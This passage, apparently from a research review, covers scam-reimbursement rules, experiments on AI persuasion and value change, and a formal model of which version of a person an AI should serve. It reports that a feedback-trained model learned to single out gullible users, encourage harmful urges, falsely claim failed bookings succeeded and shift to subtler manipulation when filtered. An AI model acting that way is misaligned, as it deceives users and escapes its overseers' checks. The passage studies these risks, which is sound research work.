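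The reimbursement rules took effect in October 2024. The sending bank must usually repay the victim within five business days, and the receiving bank bears half the cost. Reimbursement is capped at £85,000 per claim, and the sending bank may deduct up to £100. The bank can refuse a customer who did not take enough care, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but neither the deduction nor this exception applies to a customer whose vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself. The rules do not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most payments between a customer's own accounts. They would not have covered Mrs Philipp, who sent her money abroad, as the UK Supreme Court noted in its press summary, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). If she had sent the money within the UK, the cap would have limited a single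 claim to about 12 percent of her loss.

The regulator commissioned a study of the first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). An APP, or "authorised push payment", is a payment that the customer orders herself. The value of APP scams within the UK was about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54 to 65 percent, though it ranged from 21 to 94 percent between firms.

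It is harder to say how much of this the rules caused, because they applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies partly on fraud having fallen most at the firms that had the most of it. The five firms that had received the most fraudulent money for their size cut the rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, so this pattern alone would be weak evidence. Interviews add some support. One firm said its likely reimbursement bill was the main reason for new investment, including a system for holding risky payments. The study did not evaluate the power to delay payments separately, so it can't show how much delays contributed.

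Some of the fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rules don't cover. Losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics put the net benefit of the policies at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rules caused the whole rise in international fraud, and if frauds that victims had not yet reported fell in line with the rest, the estimate falls to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), replied that reimbursement "is not stopping fraud" and that victims of investment and romance frauds may take a long time to realize what has happened.

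Banks rarely reject claims because the customer wasn't cautious enough. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counted about 1,700 such rejections in the first quarter of 2026, or 2 percent of total claims. Reimbursement reached £72.6 million that quarter, the highest since the rules began, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). That may reflect more fraud, more complete repayment or late claims for earlier frauds.

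### Why confirmation fails for a captured principal

Calling a customer back exposes an impostor, because the real customer will say that she ordered nothing. If the customer herself has been deceived, a warning can expose the lie, provided she believes the warning. Mrs Philipp took three weeks to believe what Claridge had told her, but then she changed her mind within a day. She had wanted to keep the savings safe all along, so once she knew the truth, she wanted the money back. Many of the controls that banks have added since 2023 depend on customers changing their minds in this way when they learn the truth. Some banks have specialist teams who talk to customers about risky payments, which Frontier Economics says they call "breaking the spell".

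In version C, Ana would pass all of these checks, as she passed her assistant's. Her assistant waited a week, which is longer than any hold the regulations allow.

None of the rules in the Philipp case clearly leads to a different result. For Leggatt, Ana's order is valid because she gave it herself. The Australian test also favours payment, since the bank has told her everything it knows and she still wants to pay. Even the duty that Birss defended requires grounds for believing that someone is misappropriating her money, and a bank that has made its inquiries and heard her answers may no longer have any. The reimbursement rules would not help either, because they define a scam as a payment that goes to someone the customer did not intend or serves a purpose she did not intend. Ana's money goes to the recipient she intended, for the purpose she intended. Somebody would also have to make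 a claim, and she does not want the money back.

The checks may even make matters worse, because each one that Ana passes adds to the evidence that the wish is her own. A careful assistant is then more confident in serving the movement than a careless one. Waiting periods and courts that set gifts aside afterwards are other ways to protect her, but they have their own drawbacks.

The difference between a deceived customer and a captured one is less sharp than this comparison suggests. Besides lying to the Philipps, Watts turned them against the police and their banks and gave them a cause they thought worth lying for. Their loyalty to it ended when they learned that there was no investigation. Ana's attachment to the movement may also have rested on a false belief at first, because her hosts did not tell her who they were. If she had learned the truth about them in January, she might have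 stopped going to the suppers. But there was no payment to check then, and by September, when she ordered the transfer, her devotion no longer depended on that false belief.

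## Experiments and records of AI changing what people value

Ana's hosts, who were human, spent most of a year changing what she cared about. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments that bear on whether an AI system could do the same, but most measured things that change more easily than values do, such as beliefs about the facts, opinions on a policy, or choices made minutes after a conversation.

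### Manipulation learned from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration with simulated users. The researchers took a small language model that already had safety training and had it talk to users played by another language model, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up, and repeated the cycle. A company that keeps retraining its chatbot on customers' ratings would be doing much the same.

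The simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something harmful like smoking, or raised political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the urges and agreeing with extreme political views. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, which made users more likely to go ahead. When the booking tool failed, the model claimed the booking had gone through.

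At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The background descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2 percent were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. A developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find about two bad ones on average.

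The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. When they mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, the model still did nearly as much harm but scored better on public tests for flattery and toxicity. They also had a second model remove problematic conversations before each round of training. That often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

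The experiment measured ratings and momentary choices, and it shows what a model can learn from ratings. Its users were simulated and had no values that could change, so it doesn't show what a model can do to a person.

Later evidence from real users suggests that the incentive exists outside the simulation. *Who's in Charge?* examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations in which Claude risked confirming false beliefs, or making moral judgments and personal decisions for the user, got a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers usually don't train on such ratings alone. They also use a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. The paper tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgment.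 Picking the answers that this model scored highest, from as many as 32 per prompt, left the share that took over the user's judgment roughly unchanged.

### How long persuasion lasts

Most persuasion experiments with real people measure attitudes, usually by asking how much participants agree with a statement about policy. An attitude depends on both beliefs and values, so a changed rating doesn't show whether the person's beliefs or values changed.

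The first follow-ups came soon after the conversations. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI tested whether spoken persuasion changed the hypothetical party preferences of more than 3,800 people in the United States. Conversations with the AI moved opinions 65 percent as much as conversations with humans did. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations was 0.8 percent.

More of the effect lasted in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg in which British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for nine minutes on average. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the immediate shift in their views.

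The 2026 experiments comparing AI with debaters and canvassers had a much longer follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues reached 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the uncertainty around the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3. Most of the change faded in both sets of experiments, but they used different models and issues, so the figures for one month and ten months don't form a single curve.

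Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while professional canvassers raised giving by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect either effect. If the first conversation had made people care more about children in need, they should have given more the second time too. The stake was small, but the AI seems to have influenced a momentary choice rather than changed people's values.

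The most likely explanation for the AI's advantage over human persuaders is that it made more factual claims, which also suggests that it changed people's beliefs rather than their values. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far attitudes moved. This is a correlation, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. But a person persuaded by factual claims resembles Ana in version A more than in version C, since learning that the claims were false could reverse the change.

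### Writing with a slanted assistant

People can also shift their views while writing, without anyone arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards.

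*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments on an AI autocomplete tool, with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and says it occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text. Warnings about bias made little difference. Both teams surveyed people after the writing task, so the results show immediate attitudes but not how long the change lasts.

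*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but a slanted assistant determined which ideas they saw. The study can't establish cause and effect, but if the explanation is right, a writer can judge every suggestion honestly and still reach a position she would not have reached alone. Because she would agree with what she wrote, asking her about it afterwards would not reveal the assistant's influence.

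### Moral judgments and value questionnaires

Three papers from 2026 study values more directly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on killing, and one that reasoned from consequences. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all the dilemmas once more without help.

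In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other half, a similar act would do too little good to justify the harm. Someone who rejects the act in both halves seems to follow a rule against it, while someone who rejects it only in the second half seems to weigh consequences. Comparing each person's answers across the two halves gives a separate score for each tendency.

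Each version moved people towards its own principles. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based judgment and 0.98 in consequence-based judgment. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of each remained. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed with the AI, so some may simply have remembered their earlier decisions.

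The second experiment addresses part of this problem. The researchers divided 274 Americans into three groups. One discussed the dilemmas with a version of the AI that argued from rules, another with a version that argued from consequences, and a control group judged them alone. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the AI had not been set up to discuss, including mandatory vaccination and compulsory military service. People who had talked to the rule-based version made more rule-based moral judgments than the control group, and this was linked to lower willingness to vote for all 11 policies. The version that argued from consequences had no comparable effect. A shift that carries over to new questions is better evidence of a change in values than a shift on the question under discussion. However, participants rated the policies straight after the dilemmas, and the link comes from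 a statistical model relating their moral scores to their ratings.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 people in Hong Kong, most of them young adults. Participants rated the immorality of scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 to 9. A chatbot instructed to change their minds then discussed four of the scenarios with them. It argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

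Forty-seven people returned about two weeks later. On the scenarios where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was now 6.8. For the 26 people with whom it had also argued for strictness, the average rating on the strictness scenarios had risen from 3.2 to 4.4 and was now 4.7. Ratings of the scenarios paired with small talk hardly changed.

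One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way the second time anyway, because some of them were extreme by chance. The small-talk scenarios averaged about 5.5, where this drift would largely cancel out, so their stability doesn't rule out drift as the explanation. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that do. Despite the paper's title, they measured judgments of the particular scenarios discussed, which is not the same as measuring moral values. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently.

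One experiment, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), did use a standard values questionnaire. In it, 200 American adults read short portraits of people with different priorities and rated how much each one resembled them, from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating from their individual ratings, so that someone who gave high marks to everything would not seem to care more about everything. They then compared personal values, such as achievement and independence, with social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

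Each participant advised strangers on three dilemmas and filled in a third of the questionnaire after each one. In one dilemma, somebody had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked the city where they lived. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The chatbots had instructions not to promote any values or recommend a decision.

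People who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than those who had only read the text. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the difference had almost vanished. If Rahman and colleagues had stopped after the second dilemma, their results would have looked like evidence that a ten-minute chat changes human values.

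Their explanation is that a person's overall ranking of values usually changes over years, whereas the values on her mind during a decision vary with the situation. The conversation affected the values on her mind. An assistant that asks its principal, right after a long discussion, what matters to her could therefore record a passing emphasis as a lasting value.

Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which a 30-minute exercise aimed at people's values still had detectable effects four weeks later. Their own chatbots were meant to stay neutral, and one designed to promote a value might well have a longer effect.

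### Records of real conversations

Laboratory studies can't show how often people hand their moral judgments to an AI in everyday life. *Who's in Charge?* looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study used language models to classify the conversations to protect users' privacy.

*Who's in Charge?* defines a value judgment as distorted when it is "inauthentic" to the person's own values. The paper's example is someone who thinks a forest matters, talks to an AI about a plan to clear it, and is unconsciously pressured into putting economic needs first. Transcripts seldom show what a person valued beforehand, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion. They rated that potential as severe when a user systematically handed moral judgment over to the AI, for instance by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance.

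Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's value judgments. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The users had nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and they rarely challenged the answer.

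The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgments. This is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because they counted only users who expressed regret within the same conversation, and someone might come to regret, a year later, a moral judgment they took from Claude.

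A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate did contain some distorted value judgments. Users gave far fewer thumbs-up than average to these conversations and to those involving actions they regretted. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average, apparently because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. Since the coding rules count a value as distorted only if the user regrets it, the low ratings came from people who already had second thoughts. A user whose values had been changed by manipulation and who didn't regret it would probably rate the AI as the users with false beliefs did. A developer who relied on ratings to find manipulation would then miss the most successful cases.

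In the same sample, the share of conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because of changes in the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings.

Long relationships with an AI companion would be the closest parallel to Ana's suppers, since they combine affection with frequent contact and may crowd out other people. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who treated Claude as a husband or girlfriend, with a name, an anniversary and files to preserve its memories, and who said that nobody else understood them. Signs of actual distortion were more common where attachment was strong. But the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user over time or see what she had cared about before the relationship began. Claude is also a general assistant,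 and its users may differ from people who choose an app built for companionship.

### What a test of lasting value change would need

AI can change opinions and moral judgments, and some of the change lasts for weeks or months. None of these studies tested whether it can permanently change a person's core values without help from other people. Lyu's and Teng's chatbot studies come closest, but two weeks is a short time to measure change in core values, which normally takes years. Both final tests also used the same dilemmas or scenarios that participants had discussed with the chatbots.

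A proper test would have to measure people's values several times before they started using the AI, to see how much their answers vary without it. It would then randomly assign them to several months with an assistant that promotes a particular value, with an ordinary assistant, or with none. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question, which a single chat can't answer. The final measurements should come long after the conversations end, and should include topics the AI never raised and choices that require participants to give something up.

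The researchers would also have to separate values from beliefs, for instance by correcting every false claim the assistant made and then measuring participants' values again. They would have to account for the influence of friends and families too. If someone joins a group because the assistant suggested it and the group then changes her values, the assistant is only part of the cause.

Such a study would need much larger groups than Rahman's, which had 50 people each. Suppose the conversations shift values by half a standard deviation and 14 percent of that shift lasts, the same share as in Hackenburg's follow-up. The remaining effect would be 0.07 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, a simple comparison would need about 3,200 people in each group, though fewer if the researchers adjusted for starting values.

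Researchers also can't ethically set out to manipulate people's values, and Williams and colleagues gave ethical problems as one reason for not testing their manipulative models on real users. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who want to change, such as people who hope to become more patient or to care more about music, and check whether an assistant helps them do it. But these volunteers would be cooperating with the change, so even a large and lasting effect would not show that an AI could change the values of somebody who had not asked for it.

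## Bob and the conspiracy feed: a formal model of which self to serve

Even if a long experiment showed that an AI can change what people value, the AI's designers would still have to decide whether the person before the change or the person after it should judge the AI's conduct. Carroll and colleagues formalized this question. In their model, the AI has complete information about what a person wants at every moment and how its own actions will change those wants, so any remaining difficulty doesn't come from missing information.

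### A decision process in which the judge can change

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an AI making a series of choices. It consists of the states the AI can be in, the actions it can take, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a given number of steps, called the horizon. The model suits a chess program well because what counts as winning doesn't change during the game.

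Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta). It includes anything that affects how the person rates the AI's actions, such as values, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same person can rate an action 100 in one state and −100 in another. An action can also change θ, and therefore how the person rates the next action. The resulting model is called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP.

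The scores are what a good preference-learning method would find if the person, in that cognitive state, rated every possible step. Current methods can't reliably separate values from beliefs and moods, so θ combines them. The model therefore doesn't distinguish between Ana believing in a bond that doesn't exist and Ana having spent a year with the movement.

To add up a total, the AI must choose whose scores to use. The choice doesn't matter if one policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

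### Bob's feed

Bob reads a feed run by an AI. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state or leaves him there. He scores the two actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe in them. Influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

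One plausible aim is to score each step by what Bob wants at that step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 = 20. Showing him conspiracies earns −100 from natural Bob and then 100 from influenced Bob, for a total of 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 for doing nothing and 100 for conspiracies. Over *n* steps, they are 10*n* and 100*n* − 200, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will show Bob conspiracies despite his initial objection. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this aim, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

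Letting Bob judge everything at the end gives the AI an even stronger incentive to convert him, although people often understand events better in hindsight. Influenced Bob gives 100 to every step of conspiracies, including the first one, which he hated at the time. Conversion is now the higher-scoring choice even when the AI plans only one step ahead. Training chatbots on human ratings can work in a similar way, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

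If the AI instead serves Bob as he was at the start, and he started out natural, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences, every step of showing him conspiracies scores 100, so the AI keeps doing it. If he returned to his natural state and wanted the AI to stop, it would convert him again. Serving an earlier self therefore protects Bob only if someone recorded that self's preferences before the manipulation. If Ana had acquired her assistant in August, for example, its oldest record would have described a woman devoted to the movement. Asking Bob again later may not help, because influenced Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

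A defender of the current-self objective could reply that if influenced Bob gains 100 at every step, converting Bob is right. This assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale and that adding them makes sense, both of which philosophers dispute. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the two Bobs could exaggerate their scores. If natural Bob knew that his later self's scores would outweigh his, he could rate conversion at minus a million, and influenced Bob could respond with a bigger number. The results for the initial self avoid this problem because they use only one Bob's scores.

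### How far ahead the AI plans

Under the current-self objective, converting Bob is worthwhile only from the third step, so a designer might try to prevent it by limiting the AI to short plans. That would work in Bob's case, but it would also rule out any influence that takes many steps to achieve.

But an AI with a short horizon can miss the drawbacks of influence as well as its benefits. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the feed less later. Only an AI that plans ahead has a reason to avoid it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon might also make it worthwhile to get users addicted. In one example by Carroll and colleagues, influencing the person is worthwhile only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

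They also prove a result for simple cases with two cognitive states, where the AI can move the person from the first to the second but never back. If the AI can earn a higher average score after the change than the best it could earn without it, an AI that serves the current self and plans far enough ahead will make the change. Any objection from the original person counts for only a limited number of steps, while the new person's approval keeps adding to the total.

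### Derek's ambition

Serving the initial self can also harm someone whom nobody has manipulated. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate the life.

An AI that serves the initial Derek encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him for as long as it runs. It counts only the scores of the ambitious Derek, who wanted this life, and ignores those of the poet, who rates each step of it at −10. Carroll and colleagues note that one can construct similar cases in which the later person is arbitrarily more unhappy. The example also shows that an AI can have a reason to change a person's preferences even if it ignores the later ones, since fulfilling Derek's ambition changes his preferences.

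The final-self objective also fails for Derek, because its best policy is to keep him a poet until the last step and then stop encouraging him, so that the ambitious Derek returns in time to approve of the life he has led. An AI serving the current Derek would leave him alone. So the current-self objective works for Derek but not for Bob, and the reverse is true of the initial-self objective, as long as Bob started out natural.

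Not everyone will agree that the AI wrongs Derek. Some people would rather achieve something difficult than be content, and Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts on the examples are value judgments that readers may reject.

The initial-self objective can also prevent people from discovering what they might enjoy. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a human player likes delivering plates of soup and has no interest in handling onions, but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. A robot partner that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to block his way to the onions, because if he delivered one, he might start to like handling onions and deliver fewer plates of soup.

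### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, *r*(θ, *t*) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step *t*. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step *t*, and ends in state θₙ after *n* steps. The symbol Σ means the sum over all steps. Two objectives refer to the person's natural preference evolution, which is how their preferences would have changed if the AI had done nothing, and P₀ is the probability of a cognitive state in that case. For the first seven objectives, the AI chooses the policy that maximizes the formula's expected value.

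| Objective | Formula | Intuition | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ *r*(θₙ, *t*) | People judge best in hindsight | Permits any influence that the resulting person approves of |
| Initial reward | Σ *r*(θ₀, *t*) | An AI that ignores later preferences has no reason to change them | Locks in the starting preferences, yet can still change people, as with Derek |
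| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) × *r*(θ, *t*) | People change anyway, so judge each step as they would have done by then | Gives up on growth that needs the AI's help, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*), using only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged | Serving current wishes is safe if the AI can't change them | Often leaves the AI little it can do |
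| Myopic reward | *r*(θₜ, *t*), one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future won't try to shape it | Still chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r*(θ\*, *t*) | One cognitive state, θ\*, is the right judge | Somebody has to choose θ\*, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | For every θ, the expected Σ *r*(θ, *t*) is at least as high as if the AI did nothing | An AI should leave no version of the person worse off than if it didn't exist | Often permits only inaction |

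Proposals to follow a person's idealized preferences are forms of privileged reward.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow good influence without having to define it. They call a policy unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. If several policies qualify, the AI must pick one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest. Piano lessons might be unambiguously desirable. They change what a pupil enjoys, but the pupil may be glad of them both before and after.

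Bob's feed doesn't pass. Natural Bob rates each step of conspiracies 110 points below doing nothing, so he would veto even one. Doing nothing always passes, because it can't be worse than itself, and in Bob's case it is the only option that passes. The more a person's possible selves disagree, the less the AI may do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

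Another of their examples shows why a better formula is so hard to find. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores the nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised, energized Diana scores nudges 100 and being left alone −100. Bob's scores are the same. Someone may well think the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet a formula that uses only the scores and the effects of each action has to treat both cases the same way.

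Ana's gift to the movement and her gift to a religious order pose the same problem, since they differ in how she came to want each one. According to Carroll and colleagues, designers who tried to include that history in the model would find it very hard to record everything relevant. Even with a complete record, someone would still have to decide which kinds of history make a change legitimate.

### When someone else does the influencing

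In all these examples the AI changes the person, whereas a captured principal has been changed by someone else. In Bob's case, the AI also undoes the harm by stopping, while a movement works to keep its converts.

In a variant of the example, a conspiracy group tries to manipulate Bob by sending him messages at every step. He becomes or remains influenced if his assistant lets the messages through, and natural if it blocks them. Natural Bob rates blocking at 10 and letting the messages through at −100, while influenced Bob rates them at −100 and 100. These numbers are the same as before, but doing nothing now means letting the messages through.

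This makes some of the most cautious objectives work against Bob. Constrained real-time reward requires the assistant to leave his natural preference evolution unchanged, which now includes his conversion. The assistant may not block the group, because that would count as influencing him. ParetoUD gives a veto to every self Bob could become, including the influenced Bob who doesn't exist yet, and that Bob vetoes any blocking. Under natural shifts reward, the assistant blocks the first message but lets in the rest, because an unprotected Bob would have wanted them by then.

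Myopic reward does better because natural Bob wants the messages blocked and the assistant does what he wants at each step. But if a single message gets through, the assistant never blocks another.

Ana's assistant couldn't block the movement's influence, because much of it happened over supper. To model this kind of influence, suppose instead that the group converts Bob permanently at a meeting after the first step, and the assistant decides only whether to show him conspiracy theories. As before, doing nothing means not showing them. The table compares the three versions, assuming that Bob starts out natural, natural Bob is the privileged self, and the AI plans at least three steps ahead.

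| Objective | The AI is the influencer | An outsider the AI can block | An outsider the AI can't block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts Bob | Lets the messages in | Shows conspiracies once he is converted |
| Final reward | Converts Bob | Lets the messages in | Shows conspiracies from the start |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Blocks them | Never shows them |
| Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Blocks one, then lets them in | Shows conspiracies once he is converted |
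| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Lets the messages in | Shows conspiracies once he is converted |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Blocks them | Shows conspiracies once he is converted |
| Privileged reward | Leaves him alone | Blocks them | Never shows them |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Lets the messages in | Never shows them |

Only initial reward and privileged reward protect Bob in all three versions. Initial reward needs a record from before the manipulation, and privileged reward needs someone with the authority to say that natural Bob is the right judge. Both would be equally resistant to a change that Bob had made for good reasons.

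ParetoUD protects Bob in the last version only because the default is to show him nothing. It would protect Ana's savings for the same reason. If the assistant does nothing, the money stays where it is, so the earlier Ana can veto the transfer, and she could veto a gift to the religious order too. But if Ana had already set up a monthly payment to the movement, doing nothing would mean paying, and the captured Ana could veto any attempt to stop it. The outcome depends on existing arrangements, not on whether anyone manipulated her.

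### Attempts to escape the trade-off

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can be cautious, and risk an AI that does very little, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk being wrong. Later work has tried to improve on these options.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers whether an AI should follow people's latest moral preferences, their earlier ones or some combination. It argues that an AI should take account of legitimate changes and may ignore illegitimate ones in some contexts. For example, there is a case for preferring the judgments people made after deliberating over all the information they had. This would filter out careless answers but not Ana's instruction, since she had read the complaints about the movement and had a week to think about them.

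Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and want to govern it. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints.

One constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back from the end. Influenced Bob isn't dissatisfied at all, so this constraint has the same weakness as final reward. Another, inner coherence, limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and deeper values. A devoted convert may have less of this conflict than someone honestly reconsidering her life, and a warning about the movement could increase the convert's conflict.

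Bounded influence limits how far the AI may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline policy, with a cap for each moment and a budget for the whole period. Suppose the distance between natural and influenced Bob is 1, the cap is 0.5, and the baseline is doing nothing. The AI then can't convert Bob. But if an outside group is converting him, the AI can't protect him either, because doing nothing would leave him converted, and a protected Bob would be at a distance of 1 from that baseline. A designer could choose a different baseline, in which the group never contacts Bob, but would first have to decide that the group is a manipulator and not a source of legitimate change. Kanwal and Tran say that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when the person's existing course already involves harm, such as addiction.

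Their other two constraints help more. One of them, epistemic integrity, requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences do not grow. This helps Bob to the extent that conspiracy theories are false factual claims. Read literally, the formula counts growing errors no matter who causes them, so an assistant would also have to counter an outsider's lies. But the constraint covers only factual errors, so it doesn't help the captured Ana, who has her facts right.

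The fifth constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the AI to keep a person's options open when their preferences are unclear, conflicted or unstable. Ana's priorities reversed within a year, so the assistant has a reason to delay an irreversible transfer without first deciding which Ana is right. But it is hard to set how long the delay should last. The movement could simply wait if a few months of consistent answers were enough, while the Ana who joined the religious order could never give her money away if no amount of consistency were enough.

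Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and all the limits open, and they accept that someone must still decide which changes count as improvements. Their constraints mostly divide the original choice into several smaller ones. This is somewhat useful because designers can debate a cap on influence or a rule about false beliefs without agreeing on a complete theory of legitimate change.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* examines whole populations. In its model, a user's values move towards those that suit the surrounding society at a rate *w*. The AI pulls them back with strength α towards its record of the user's past values, which it updates at a rate λ. If society's values drift at a steady speed *v*, a single user ends up trailing them by *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*). With the paper's default settings (α and λ of 0.1 and *w* of 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without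 the AI's pull.

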